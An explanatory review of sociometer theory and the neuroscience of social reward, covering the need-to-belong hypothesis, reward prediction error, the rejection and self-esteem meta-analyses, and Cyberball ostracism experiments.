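# Sociometer theory and the neuroscience of social reward

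## The need to belong and the idea of approval as a reward

Sociometer theory is the idea in social psychology that people's feelings about themselves work as an internal gauge of how much others value and accept them. Researchers in the neuroscience of social reward study how the brain registers good and bad treatment by other people, and whether it handles a compliment much as it handles food or money. Both fields start from the fact that other people's opinions change what a person does. For example, a cook may make a new dish again after guests praise it, and a student may keep quiet for the rest of term after a question draws a laugh.

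Social media platforms hold large records of how people respond to approval. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by about 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. When likes were frequent, Instagram users waited about 18% less time before posting again, a difference of roughly eight hours. On the forums, the reduction ranged from 8% to 18%. This correlation could have another cause, since someone on an eventful holiday may post more often and also post better pictures. So the researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people shared memes for 25 minutes and received likes they believed came from other users. Each post drew 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. The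 effect is modest, but the likes came from apparent strangers and had no consequences.

A like is only a mark on a screen. For it to change someone's behaviour, the brain has to turn it into a signal, as it does with a nod or a snub. What is that signal, and what inputs does the brain use to compute it?

### The 1995 hypothesis

In *The Need to Belong*, the most influential account of belonging as a motive, Baumeister and Leary (1995) proposed that people have a basic drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. People want frequent contact that is pleasant, or at least mostly free of conflict, and they want it with someone they believe cares about their welfare and will continue to. Chats with a series of friendly strangers should therefore not meet the need to belong, and neither should a devoted spouse who lives on the other side of the world.

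Baumeister and Leary set nine conditions for calling a motive "fundamental". It should operate in all but adverse circumstances, stir emotion, steer thinking, cause harm beyond passing distress when thwarted, and prompt people to seek satisfaction until they have enough. It should be present in everyone and should not derive from another motive. It should also affect many kinds of behaviour and help to explain patterns outside psychology, such as in history or economics. They named two findings that would count against their claim that the need to belong is fundamental: many people living happy, healthy lives in isolation, or many people showing no reaction when their relationships were about to change.

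Much of their evidence concerns how easily bonds form. In the Robbers Cave study of 1961, Muzafer Sherif's team randomly divided boys who had never met into two groups, and strong loyalties quickly formed. Henri Tajfel found that people favoured members of their own group even when the grouping was arbitrary, and a later study found the same when a lottery assigned the groups. Tajfel's result is robust, but giving a bigger share to an anonymous group-mate is very different from forming a lasting bond of care. Bonds formed under unpleasant conditions are stronger evidence, because simple association should make people dislike whoever was with them. Among American veterans of the Second World War, ties forty years later were closest in units that had seen heavy combat and lost comrades. In a laboratory version, receiving electric shocks together reliably increased liking only among firstborns.

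People are also reluctant to break social bonds. Members of training groups with a fixed end date promise reunions, few of which take place, and many people stay with partners who abuse them. Baumeister and Leary conceded that there are other explanations for this behavior and that nobody can run the decisive experiment.

If belonging is a need like hunger, people should seek fewer new relationships once they have enough, and one relationship should be able to replace another. Students in one study had most of their meaningful interactions with the same six people. New couples see less of their old friends, though limited time could also explain this. There is also evidence of substitution. Women in prison form make-believe families with one another, and divorced people's higher risks of illness and early death shrink or vanish when they remarry. An unmet need should also cause harm, and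 divorced people entered mental hospitals at a rate at least 3 and perhaps as much as 22 times that of married people. However, mental illness also breaks up marriages, which accounts for an unknown part of that gap.

### How the hypothesis has fared

The two-part claim separates this hypothesis from the truism that people like company, but no one tested it directly for three decades. In *A direct test of the belongingness hypothesis*, Malone, Pillow and colleagues (2026) asked three samples of American students (872, 581 and 284 people) to list everyone very close to them and rate each relationship on seven criteria drawn from the 1995 paper, including weekly contact, little conflict, mutual concern and an expectation that it would last. Relationships that met all seven counted as "whole" and the rest as "partial". In every sample, students with more whole relationships reported a stronger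 sense of belonging, while students with more partial ones reported a slightly weaker sense. Additional whole relationships also tended to add less. In the largest sample, average belonging on a seven-point scale was 5.21 for students with no whole relationship, 5.57 with one, 5.84 with two, 6.02 with three and 6.20 with four or more. This flattening was statistically significant in two of the three samples.

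This is good evidence for the pattern the hypothesis predicts, but weaker evidence for the strength of the need. Malone and colleagues chose their thresholds partly by checking which ones best predicted belonging in a pilot group of 81. Students also rated both their relationships and their own sense of belonging, so lonely students may have judged their friends more harshly. Students with no whole relationship still scored 5.21 out of 7 on belonging, which does not look like the severe deprivation that Baumeister and Leary expected.

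Two other data sets are relevant to different parts of the claim. In *The importance of high quality real-life social interactions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, people in Germany repeatedly reported their mood during contact restrictions. They felt better when they were with someone in person than when alone, but online contact made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that people need actual contact as well as the knowledge that they have a bond. In *Brain and molecular mechanisms underlying the nonlinear association between close friendships*, a study of children, a curve described the link between number of close friends and mental health better than a straight line did, but the curvature accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in any mental health score.

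Gabriel (2021), in *Reflections on the 25th anniversary of Baumeister & Leary's seminal paper*, counted 22,000 citations of that paper and described how the idea had widened from close relationships to all kinds of social connection. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The relentless pursuit of acceptance and belonging*, include brief exchanges with strangers. Customers who smiled at and chatted with a barista left in a better mood, and a feeling of belonging statistically accounted for the difference. They also count pets, comfort food and favourite television programmes as partial substitutes for company.

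In the 1995 version of the hypothesis, strangers mattered mainly as possible future friends. If, as in the wider version, a television character can partly satisfy the need to belong, then a contented recluse with a television no longer counts as evidence against the hypothesis, and one of its two stated tests is much weaker.

Leary and Gabriel regret the name "need to belong", because a person doesn't "belong" to a best friend. They also point out that some efforts to join a group have nothing to do with an evolved need, as when a businessperson joins an association to find customers. They leave open whether there is one motive or at least five, for communities, working coalitions, mates, kin and friends. The criteria for acceptance differ among these relationships, which favours several motives, but one kind of relationship can partly substitute for another, which favours a shared motive.

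### Five things that experiments run together

Belonging, in the 1995 sense, means having a place in lasting relationships with people who care. Acceptance is narrower and can change from minute to minute. Leary and Gabriel define it through "relational value", which is how much others value having a relationship with a person. People feel accepted when their relational value is as high as they want it to be and rejected when it falls short, so even a loving spouse's remark can hurt if it makes them feel less valued than they want to be. Approval is a favourable judgement of a person or something they did. Status is standing that people earn by seeming useful to a group's goals. Affection is warmth towards someone, regardless of their merits.

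Acceptance and approval often occur separately. Colleagues may respect a surgeon's skill but never invite the surgeon to lunch, and a grandmother may adore her grandson but think his career is a mistake. Leary and Gabriel note that people sometimes play dumb, giving up approval of their competence to be liked. Baumeister and Leary drew a similar distinction in discussing psychotherapy, where they thought clients were helped by being accepted rather than by being highly appraised. They still linked the two, calling approval a prerequisite for forming and keeping bonds.

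Researchers often measure one of the five and write about another. A like is approval of a post, frequently from a stranger, and is weak evidence of whether anyone would help the poster. Leary and Gabriel complain that studies of exclusion, rejection and ostracism use different terms and methods for what may be the same thing, and they propose to treat them all as cases of low relational value. That is a sensible way to organise a review, but it helps less with the question of inputs, because a brain could detect approval in a face within a second, whereas judging a bond takes months of memory and a guess about the future.

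### Reward, value and prediction error

In learning theory a reward is a signal that makes the behaviour leading to it more likely. It need not feel pleasant. Value is the amount of reward that a learner expects to follow from a situation or an action. A prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, and the learner uses it to correct the expectation:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − old expectation)

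The learning rate is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose someone expects 10 likes and gets 20, with a learning rate of 0.2. The prediction error is 10, and the expectation moves up by 2, to 12. If the next post also gets 20, the error is 8 and the expectation rises to 13.6. After enough posts with 20 likes, the expectation is close to 20, and a post that gets 10 produces a negative error, even though 10 was the original expectation.

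Lindström and colleagues used a related rule to model the timing of posts. In their model, posting again quickly takes more effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. When the average rate of likes is higher, a person misses more likes per idle hour, so the best waiting time is shorter. This model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which each person posts at a steady rate regardless of likes. One cluster of users had very low learning rates and hardly responded to likes. The model assumes that a like is a reward but does not explain why.

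Dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain cells in the midbrain release, may carry the prediction error. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from such cells in monkeys and found that many fired when fruit juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light and no longer at the juice, and they paused if the juice failed to come. This pattern fits a prediction error rather than pleasure, since the monkey presumably still enjoyed the juice. One of the main destinations of this dopamine is the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens and responds to many kinds of reward.

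In living people, researchers mostly study this region with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When neurons in an area become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there. The scanner detects this change because oxygen-rich blood has slightly different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood. The signal peaks about five seconds after the event and combines the activity of large numbers of neurons in each small cube of tissue. Researchers compare two conditions, such as praise and neutral remarks, and report where the signal differs. fMRI does not measure dopamine or pleasure, and a stronger signal in a region does not by itself show that the region caused anything the person felt or did.

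### Is praise a reward in itself?

Some rewards, such as the taste of sugar, work without any learning. Theorists call these primary, or innate, rewards. Others become rewarding because they predict something else, as money does once people learn what it can buy. Praise could belong to either class. Children might be born finding signs of approval rewarding. Or they might be born liking milk, warmth and relief from distress, learn that adults provide these more readily when pleased, and end up working for the pleased expression.

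If approval is a primary reward, the brain must have evolved some way to detect it. Such a detector would be hard to evolve because approval takes so many forms, many of them in languages that did not exist when the brain evolved. If approval is a learned reward, the brain needs no special detector, but approval should become less rewarding to someone for whom praise has long since stopped leading to anything else. Both could also be partly true, since people might find a smile or a gentle touch innately rewarding and then learn to value a good newspaper review.

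Baumeister and Leary considered the need to belong innate. They supposed that evolution had made social contact pleasant and its absence distressing, which made contact reinforcing. In support, they cited early work by Jaak Panksepp, who linked social bonding to the brain's own opioids. They admitted that the least well supported part of their theory was probably the claim that the need does not derive from other motives.

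It is hard to tell from behaviour whether approval satisfies an appetite or is a purely learned reward. In 1958, Gewirtz and Baer found that praise improved children's performance on a task, especially if the children had first spent a short time alone. Children did not improve if they had just been interviewed by an adult who admired whatever they said about themselves. Later studies replicated the pattern and found that it did not extend to non-social rewards. This looks like an appetite for approval, which company can satisfy as food satisfies hunger. But a purely learned reward would also lose its effect after such an interview, because an adult who admires everything teaches the child that admiration carries no information.

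Brain scans do not settle whether approval is an innate reward or a learned one. Lindström and colleagues cite imaging studies in which likes and other social rewards engaged much the same mechanisms as non-social rewards. But money, which is clearly a learned reward, also activates the ventral striatum, so we would expect praise to activate it in either case.

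## The sociometer experiments: does exclusion lower self-esteem?

Sociometer theory proposes that the brain registers other people's opinions through self-esteem. The psychologist Mark Leary set out the theory in *Making Sense of Self-Esteem* (1999), where he describes a gauge that continuously monitors the social environment for signs of a person's relational value. He argues that early humans who belonged to groups were more likely to survive and have children, so it would have helped them to notice rejection in time to respond. When relational value looks low or starts to fall, the person notices the threat and feels worse about themselves, which gives them a reason to act.

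Psychologists distinguish state self-esteem, how people feel about themselves at the moment, from trait self-esteem, how they usually feel about themselves. In Leary's account, state self-esteem is the gauge's current reading, and trait self-esteem is its resting level when there is no new information about acceptance or rejection.

Leary thinks self-esteem is a gauge of how much other people value us, rather than something we need for its own sake, as many psychologists had assumed. Just as a driver who stops for petrol wants fuel rather than a higher reading on the gauge, people who seem to be protecting their self-esteem are mostly trying to stop others from valuing them less. Leary points out that events other people know about affect self-esteem much more than events only the person knows about, which would be odd if self-esteem were a purely private judgement. He also doubts that low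 self-esteem causes depression, loneliness or crime. He thinks a history of rejection causes both these problems and the low self-esteem, and that courses that raise self-esteem work because they teach social skills and make people feel more valued.

Self-flattery is harder to explain on this view. Someone who privately decides that a failed exam was unfair feels better without becoming more acceptable to anyone else.

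Leary also claims that the sociometer is especially sensitive to drops in relational value. If so, someone whose friends are losing interest in them should feel worse than someone whose acquaintances never showed much interest. Most experiments can't test this because they give participants feedback only once. In *Reactions to acceptance and rejection*, Buckley, Winkel and Leary gave people one of four sequences of feedback: constant acceptance, increasing acceptance, increasing rejection or constant rejection. Increasing rejection produced more negative reactions than constant rejection, as the theory predicts. In this respect self-esteem looks more like a prediction error than a running total, an idea that later models make precise.

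*The Nature and Function of Self-Esteem* (Leary and Baumeister, 2000) presents a second version of the theory, in which self-esteem reflects people's general sense of being the kind of person others would want a relationship with, and therefore of how likely such relationships are in the future. A gauge of current acceptance should respond to every snub, but this broader estimate should hardly change when one stranger in a laboratory declines to work with someone, just as one bad review hardly changes the average rating of a restaurant with thousands of reviews.

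### The five studies of 1995

Leary and three colleagues published the founding evidence in 1995, in a paper with five studies. The sample sizes and effect sizes given here come from *Rejection Elicits Emotional Reactions but Neither Causes Immediate Distress nor Lowers Self-Esteem* (Blackhart, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) or are derived from its figures.

Three of the studies are correlational. In Study 1, 150 people judged how various actions would make them feel about themselves and whether those actions would lead others to accept or reject them. The two sets of judgements correlated at about 0.6. But people's own moral standards could explain much of this correlation, since most people believe cheating is wrong and also expect others to think badly of a cheat. In Study 2, 160 people described a real social situation and rated how included they had felt and how they had felt about themselves.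 The ratings correlated at about 0.67, but memory may have inflated this figure, because someone who remembers a party as miserable may remember everything about it as bad.

Study 5 measured lasting, or trait, self-esteem rather than passing feelings. Among 220 people, those who generally felt included by others had higher trait self-esteem, with a correlation of about 0.53. Both ratings came from the same person, so a gloomy outlook could lower both. In school studies where classmates reported who was liked and who was not, the correlations with self-esteem were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. A weaker link is still consistent with the theory, because self-esteem can only respond to acceptance that a person perceives.

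Studies 3 and 4 were experiments. In Study 3, 112 students met in small groups, exchanged information about themselves and said whom they would like to work with. Each student then learned that they would work either with the group or alone. Half were told that this depended on the other members' preferences, and half that it depended on a random draw. They then rated how they felt about themselves. Students apparently rejected by the group felt worse about themselves than those apparently chosen, by roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Students excluded by the random draw did not feel worse about themselves than those it included.

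In Study 4, which replaced the group with a single partner, exclusion again lowered self-feelings when the partner chose it but not when it was random. The researchers also tested whether excluded people were only adjusting their answers to make an impression, but this did not explain the effect.

The contrast between choice and chance is the critical test because it keeps the outcome the same and changes only what that outcome reveals. Working alone may be dull, and missing out on a group may be disappointing, but both are equally true after a random draw. If self-esteem simply followed disappointment, or the amount of company people got, both kinds of exclusion should have lowered it. A gauge of relational value should respond only when the exclusion carries news of what others think, and this is what Leary's team found. (Later experiments with a computerised ball game complicate the matter,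 since people there react even to exclusion by a machine.)

The contrast doesn't rule out some other explanations. A group might pass someone over because it doesn't want their company or because it thinks they would be bad at the task. The students could have been responding to disapproval of their ability, or to a loss of status, as much as to a loss of acceptance.

A gap in self-esteem between excluded and accepted people could arise because exclusion lowers self-esteem, because acceptance raises it, or both. In Blackhart and colleagues' table, the excluded people in Study 4 scored about 0.46 standard deviations below those whom the partner had accepted, but no lower than a neutral comparison group. The table gives that second difference as exactly zero, which may stand for a result that the original paper reported only as not significant.

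### People who say they do not care

Many people say that others' opinions don't affect how they feel about themselves. If they are right, the sociometer is not a universal part of human psychology. Leary, Gallagher and colleagues (2003) tested this claim in *The invalidity of disclaimers about the effects of social feedback on self-esteem*. Their two experiments compared people who made the claim with people who said that others' opinions did affect them.

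In Wake Forest University's *Who cares what others think?* (2003), students first completed a measure of self-esteem. They then filled out questionnaires about themselves and learned whether others in their group, having seen the answers, would like to get to know them better. Approval and disapproval affected students equally, whether or not they had said they cared about others' opinions. People who deny caring about opinion in general might still admit that they would care in a case like this one, so in the second experiment Leary described the exact situation to the students weeks in advance and asked how it would affect them. Their predictions also made no difference to how they reacted.

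This is a good reason to distrust questionnaires that ask people how much they care about approval. It also fits the theory's claim that the monitoring mostly happens outside awareness. But while people may underestimate how much a rejection affects their self-esteem, they may overestimate how much it affects their mood. *Social Rejection, Control, Numbness, and Emotion* (Baumeister, DeWall and Vohs, 2009) describes an experiment in which some people went through a rejection and others only imagined the same procedure. Those who imagined it expected to be extremely upset, while those who experienced it reported feeling neutral.

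### Two meta-analyses with different answers

Two meta-analyses, which average the effects found across many studies, were published in 2009 and seem to contradict each other on whether rejection lowers self-esteem. Gerber and Wheeler, in *On Being Rejected*, combined 88 experimental studies and concluded that rejection moderately lowers self-esteem, by 0.70 standard deviations. Blackhart and colleagues combined 192 studies, including unpublished ones, and concluded that rejection does not lower self-esteem.

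Blackhart and colleagues reported their effects on a different scale. Their main results for laboratory experiments are given below, converted to standard deviations by assuming that the compared groups were equal in size.

| Comparison | Difference in self-esteem | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted people above rejected people | 0.65 | 43 |
| Accepted people above neutral controls | 0.55 | 8 |
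| Neutral controls above rejected people | 0.06 | 15 |

When Blackhart and colleagues compared rejected people with everyone else combined, the gap in self-esteem was about 0.61, close to Gerber and Wheeler's 0.70. The two teams therefore largely agree on the size of the overall gap but disagree about where it comes from. Most experiments compare rejected people with accepted people, and an average made up mostly of these comparisons can't show whether rejection lowered self-esteem or acceptance raised it. When Blackhart and colleagues separated the comparisons, nearly all of the gap came from acceptance raising self-esteem above the neutral level.

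Self-esteem rose after acceptance but did not change after rejection, which Blackhart and colleagues call a central challenge to sociometer theory. This is worse for the theory than if self-esteem had responded to neither, because Leary claims that self-esteem is particularly sensitive to drops in acceptance. Rejection changed mood more than acceptance did, so the rejections were not simply too trivial to notice.

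The gap in self-esteem was also larger when people heard the news directly from the person rejecting them (about 0.76 standard deviations) than when an experimenter passed it on (0.28). Results also varied between laboratories. The gap was about 0.91 in studies by Leary's group and by Kipling Williams's group, which specialises in ostracism (being ignored and left out). It was 0.55 in studies by independent researchers and slightly below zero in those by Roy Baumeister, Jean Twenge and their colleagues. Baumeister and Twenge's group often told people that their personality made them likely to end up alone later in life, and it used neutral controls more often than others did. Blackhart and colleagues suspected that such differences in method explained the differences between laboratories, but they had too few studies to show it.

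Leary and Gabriel object to testing emotional reactions by telling people they will have a lonely future, because nobody has rejected them. The objection seems just as fair for self-esteem, since a forecast of loneliness at sixty is no evidence that the people around someone value them less today. But the forecast should matter a great deal under the version of the theory in which self-esteem estimates future prospects.

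Timing may also explain some of the disagreement. The largest gap in Blackhart and colleagues' analysis, about 1.6 standard deviations, came from studies in which people relived a past rejection. Perhaps self-esteem falls only after people have had time to brood. But there were only three such studies, none had a neutral control, and people asked to recall a rejection will naturally pick a bad one. Baumeister and colleagues add that people remember their feelings partly by working out how they must have felt. Since nearly everyone expects rejection to hurt, people should report more distress when asked how they felt at the time than when asked how they feel now. This argument was about mood, but it applies to self-esteem as well.

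Baumeister and colleagues also accused Gerber and Wheeler of leaving out inconvenient results. One article had reported six experiments, three with significant effects on emotion and three without, and they say that Gerber and Wheeler included only the three with significant effects. If such omissions were common, they would inflate the average effect on mood, but they are unlikely to explain the dispute over self-esteem, because the two overall estimates are so similar. Baumeister was not a neutral critic, since he co-authored Blackhart's meta-analysis and his laboratory had produced many of the null results in question.

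### Is a neutral control neutral?

Defenders of the theory mostly object to the comparison with neutral controls. Leary and Gabriel argue that nobody knows whether people in the control groups felt neither valued nor devalued, or whether neutral self-esteem even makes sense as a concept. They add that people usually take objectively neutral feedback as a rejection. For example, someone who describes themselves to a stranger and gets an indifferent response may well feel disliked.

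Their evidence for this comes from *Calibrating the sociometer* (1998), which reports four experiments by Leary and three colleagues. In three, people imagined a reaction from another person, ranging from very negative to very positive, and in the fourth they received a real evaluation. In all four, self-feelings followed the other person's appraisal along an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. On such a curve, harsh rejection lowers self-esteem little more than mild rejection does, because mild rejection already brings it near the floor. If neutral feedback also falls near the floor, rejected people and neutral controls should score about the same, and both should score below accepted people, which is the pattern Blackhart and colleagues found.

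This reply works well for controls who received lukewarm feedback, but it is less convincing for those who received no feedback, which is Blackhart and colleagues' example of a neutral condition. It may also make the theory too easy to defend. If any control group whose self-esteem matches the rejected group's is assumed to have felt rejected, no comparison between groups could show that rejection fails to lower self-esteem. Measuring the same people's self-esteem before and after rejection would be a better test, since each person's starting level would serve as the baseline.

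Leary and Gabriel also cite 2013 experiments by Bernstein and colleagues, which used both explicit and implicit measures of self-esteem. Implicit measures infer people's attitudes to themselves without asking directly. The results suggested that rejection does lower self-esteem, but that explicit measures do not show this drop when people want to manage the impression they make. Leary's team had found in 1995 that concern with appearances did not produce the effect of exclusion, but such concern may sometimes hide it.

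Blackhart and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people defend themselves against isolated rejections. A student can decide that the group had bad taste or that the task was silly, but has no reason to explain away a compliment. The researchers think this fits best with Leary and Baumeister's idea of self-esteem as an estimate of general eligibility. Being chosen by a stranger in a laboratory doesn't enlarge anyone's social circle, but people may take it as a sign that others will like them too. Blackhart and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence of these defences. If the defences exist, they are a problem for the theory's evolutionary account, because a warning of rejection would give little protection if people could dismiss it so easily.

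### Self-esteem outside the laboratory

Real rejections are harder to dismiss and often go on for years. In 28 studies of exclusion in everyday life, Blackhart and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.28 between rejection and lower self-esteem. People may shrug off a single rejection but not a long series of them, though the correlation would fit equally well if people with low self-esteem are withdrawn or hard to be around, so others avoid them.

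Diary studies examine the process more directly. *Self-esteem reactions to social interactions* compared self-esteem with contact with friends, relatives and romantic partners across days, people and nations. Self-esteem varied from day to day with the quality of people's relationships, and the amount of contact mattered in combination with its quality. This would be expected if self-esteem gauges relational value, since an afternoon with someone who seems bored gives little evidence of being valued.

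Longer studies suggest that relationships and self-esteem affect each other. In 2020 the psychologists Michelle Harris and Ulrich Orth combined longitudinal studies that had followed tens of thousands of people. Good relationships predicted later rises in self-esteem, and high self-esteem predicted later improvements in relationships. Both effects were small and about the same size. The first finding supports sociometer theory. The second is harder to reconcile with Leary's 1999 claim that there was no direct evidence that self-esteem had any causal role in thought, emotion or behaviour, but it does not refute him. A gauge of acceptance would also predict later relationships if people acted on its reading, and a third factor, such as a cheerful temperament, could improve both.

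### Several gauges, or a gauge of status

If self-esteem does follow social feedback, it may follow acceptance in particular kinds of relationship rather than acceptance in general. Lee Kirkpatrick and Bruce Ellis argued in 2001 that evolution was unlikely to have produced a single gauge for all relationships, because different relationships pose such different problems. A person can be a popular friend and an unsuccessful suitor, and an average of the two would be of little use for deciding what to do about either. They proposed separate gauges for such things as mating, friendship and group membership. They also suggested that, besides warning of rejection, the gauges guide people towards partners and allies who are likely to accept them.

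The thesis *An Evolutionary-Psychological Interpretation of Self-Esteem* tested this idea with two experiments modelled on those of 1995. The effect of exclusion on self-esteem depended on characteristics of both the excluded person and whoever excluded them. However, a single gauge could also produce this result if it gave more weight to people whose opinion matters. The evidence for separate gauges would be stronger if a romantic rejection lowered someone's view of themselves as a partner and made them aim lower in romance, but left their confidence as a friend or colleague intact.

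Other researchers think that self-esteem is at least partly a gauge of status. In 1980 Jerome Barkow proposed that it evolved to monitor dominance, since dominant individuals had better access to mates and resources. More recently Nikhila Mahadevan, Aiden Gregg and Constantine Sedikides developed hierometer theory, in which self-regard tracks a person's place in a hierarchy and helps regulate how assertively they behave. Pressing a claim is safer for someone with high standing, so people with low standing may do better to give way.

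Status and acceptance are hard to separate. Leary and Gabriel suggest asking whether others would value the relationship just as much if the person lost the skill, money or contacts that make them useful. If not, the person has status or usefulness rather than relational value. But Leary and Gabriel also note that status often brings acceptance, because people like having relationships with those who help their group succeed. A promotion might therefore raise someone's self-esteem either because they now rank higher or because they expect more invitations.

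Mahadevan and her colleagues tried to separate the effects of status and inclusion, using surveys that measured both and experiments that varied each independently. In the surveys, higher status and greater inclusion were each associated with higher self-esteem, and in the experiments each raised it. Narcissism, a grandiose and entitled form of self-regard, rose with status but not with inclusion. These results count against theories in which self-esteem monitors only acceptance or only rank.

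They also suggest another reading of the 1995 experiments. When a group chooses others over someone, it shows that it values that person's company less, and it also gives them a lower status than the people it chose. Exclusion by random draw does neither. Comparing the two kinds of exclusion therefore shows that self-esteem responds to what others think, but not whether it responds to being liked or to being looked up to.

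## Being left out by computers and by despised groups

In experiments with a computer game called Cyberball, people report feeling rejected when a machine excludes them, when a group they despise excludes them, and even when exclusion earns them money. These results suggest that people mind being left out even when they know nobody has judged them, whereas the random draw in the 1995 experiments suggests they should not.

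### How the game works

Kipling Williams first ran the game with a real ball. A participant sat in a waiting room with two people who secretly worked for the experimenter. One of them noticed a ball and began to throw it around. After a few rounds, the two stopped throwing it to the participant or looking at them, and kept playing happily for about four minutes. Williams (2007) explains in *Ostracism* that the computer version needs no actors and is less traumatic. It also works online or with a participant in a brain scanner.

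In Cyberball, the experimenter tells participants that the study is about mental visualisation. They play catch on a screen with two other people who have supposedly joined over the internet, and they try to picture the players, the setting and the temperature. The program controls both of the other players. The experimenter also says that it doesn't matter who throws or catches, so that people who miss out on the ball won't think they are failing at the task. Most experiments use 30 throws and take less than five minutes. Included participants get the ball about ten times. Excluded participants get it once or twice near the start and then watch the others throw it to each other until the game ends, without being told that they have been left out or why.

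Afterwards, players fill in a questionnaire about how they felt during the game. It covers four things that Williams regards as basic needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and "meaningful existence", the sense of being noticed and mattering. One short version has a single scale for each need, running from rejected to accepted, devalued to valued, powerless to powerful, and invisible to recognised. Researchers often average the answers into one score.

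Williams, Cheung and Choi (2000) recruited 1,486 people from 62 countries for the first online experiment in *Cyberostracism*. Distress increased steadily with exclusion. People who received the ball only twice felt worst, followed by those who received a sixth of the throws and those who received a fair share. People who received more than their share felt best.

### Machines, the Klan and money

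Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to find a form of exclusion too mild to hurt. They told some participants they were playing against a computer and others that they were playing with people. Exclusion lowered satisfaction of all four needs by similar amounts in both groups. It also made no difference whether participants thought the other players were choosing freely or following a script.

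*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015), which combined 120 Cyberball experiments, lists the two experiments as having 62 and 77 participants. Exclusion made people feel worse by 1.63 and 1.75 standard deviations under the ordinary conditions, and the special conditions changed this by only about 0.1 and 0.3. But with fewer than 20 people in each group, either experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

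Larger studies confirm that people react to being excluded by a program. In *Expecting Exclusion*, Jauch, Büttner and colleagues told participants from the start that the other players were computer-generated. In two of their studies, with 258 and 337 people, included players felt much the same after the game as before, while excluded players felt far worse.

In 2007 Gonsalkorale and Williams told each of 97 people that the other players shared their politics, supported the main rival party, or sympathised with an Australian branch of the Ku Klux Klan. Exclusion by Klan sympathisers hurt no less than exclusion by the others. Participants did distinguish between the groups, because exclusion made them think worse of the other players' group only when that group was the Klan. Fayant, Muller and colleagues (2014), in *Is Ostracism by a Despised Outgroup Really Hurtful?*, repeated the experiment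 and also asked people directly whether they felt hurt. When they combined theirs with the original results, exclusion by the despised group was still not significantly less hurtful. However, Pfundmair, Hales and Williams (2024), in *Ostracism and Extremism*, cite other work in which exclusion by people's own group hurt more than exclusion by outsiders.

In Van Beest and Williams's 2006 experiments, players lost 50 cents each time they received the ball, so excluded players ended up with more money. They were still distressed. In the two experiments that Hartgerink and colleagues list, with about 135 and 111 people, the money changed the effect of exclusion by only about 0.1 standard deviations. People even disliked being left out when the ball was a bomb they expected to explode and kill the player holding it.

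Only the computer experiments remove the disapproving person altogether. Klan sympathisers are still people with opinions, and a player who profits from exclusion may still think that the others dislike them.

In *Excluded by Robots*, Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021) used two robots that look nothing like people, one resembling a desk lamp and the other a ball rolling on a dome. A hidden magnet moved a real ball around a table, and the robots turned to follow it. Thirty-six people each played one game of 39 throws and received 4, 13 or 29 of them. Those who received 4 reported a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence than those who received 13, but their self-esteem was not significantly lower. With 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate drop. In an earlier study that Erel and colleagues describe, people's self-esteem did fall when a robot told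 them after a game of Connect 4 that it didn't want to play with them again.

Very small cues can also make people feel excluded. In 2010 Wirth and colleagues asked people to imagine interacting with someone whose face appeared on a screen. When the eyes looked away, people felt less valued and had lower self-esteem on both explicit and implicit measures. Leng, Zhu and colleagues (2018) adapted this method in *Neural Temporal Dynamics of Social Exclusion Elicited by Averted Gaze*. Their 15 participants were students who had just interviewed for a university club and were waiting for the result. The students felt more excluded and distressed when they saw photographs of their interviewers looking away than when the interviewers looked at them. Electrical activity recorded from the scalp differed between the two kinds of photograph within about a quarter of a second. That would be fast enough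 for an automatic reaction, but the difference could just reflect how the pictures looked. The students also had good reason to treat an interviewer's gaze as a sign of the decision, so the experiment doesn't show that gaze has an effect without that belief.

### How large the effect is

Hartgerink and colleagues found that, across the 120 experiments and their 11,869 participants, excluded people scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included people on the first measure after the game. This is about twice the self-esteem gap that the 2009 meta-analyses found for rejection in general, although most Cyberball studies measure more than self-esteem.

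The results vary widely between experiments. Hartgerink and colleagues' estimate of the spread implies that about 95% of true effects should lie between 3.2 standard deviations worse and 0.5 better. Differences in procedure explain little of this variation. The results still varied a great deal across 19 very similar experiments, which all used three players, 30 throws and the same kind of questionnaire. The average effect in these experiments was even larger, at 2.05 standard deviations. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects. Hartgerink and colleagues doubt that this comes from researchers leaving null results unpublished, since an effect this large is easy to detect. Their argument supports the existence of the effect more strongly than its exact size.

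By the last measure in each experiment, taken on average just under five minutes after the game, the difference had fallen to about 0.73 standard deviations. This drop is weak evidence of recovery, because the time elapsed did not predict the size of the effect and the first and last measures were often of different things. For example, an experiment might begin with a questionnaire about needs and end by measuring how much money people gave to a stranger. Better evidence comes from a study that Kawamoto, Ura and Nittono (2015) describe in *Intrapersonal and interpersonal processes of social exclusion*. After 45 minutes, excluded people's needs were back to the level of included people's, though socially anxious people recovered more slowly.

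### A crude alarm and slower second thoughts

Williams explains these results by proposing that people have a quick, crude alarm for exclusion. For early humans, failing to notice exclusion could have been fatal, while a false alarm would have caused only a little distress. Evolution would therefore have favoured an alarm that goes off too often. The alarm causes pain, which draws attention to the exclusion before the person has worked out who is responsible or whether it matters.

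The person then thinks more slowly about why the exclusion happened and tries to restore whichever needs it threatened most. Williams expects threats to belonging and self-esteem to make people friendlier, and threats to control and recognition to make them more domineering or aggressive. If exclusion continues for months or years, he expects people to give up and become helpless and depressed.

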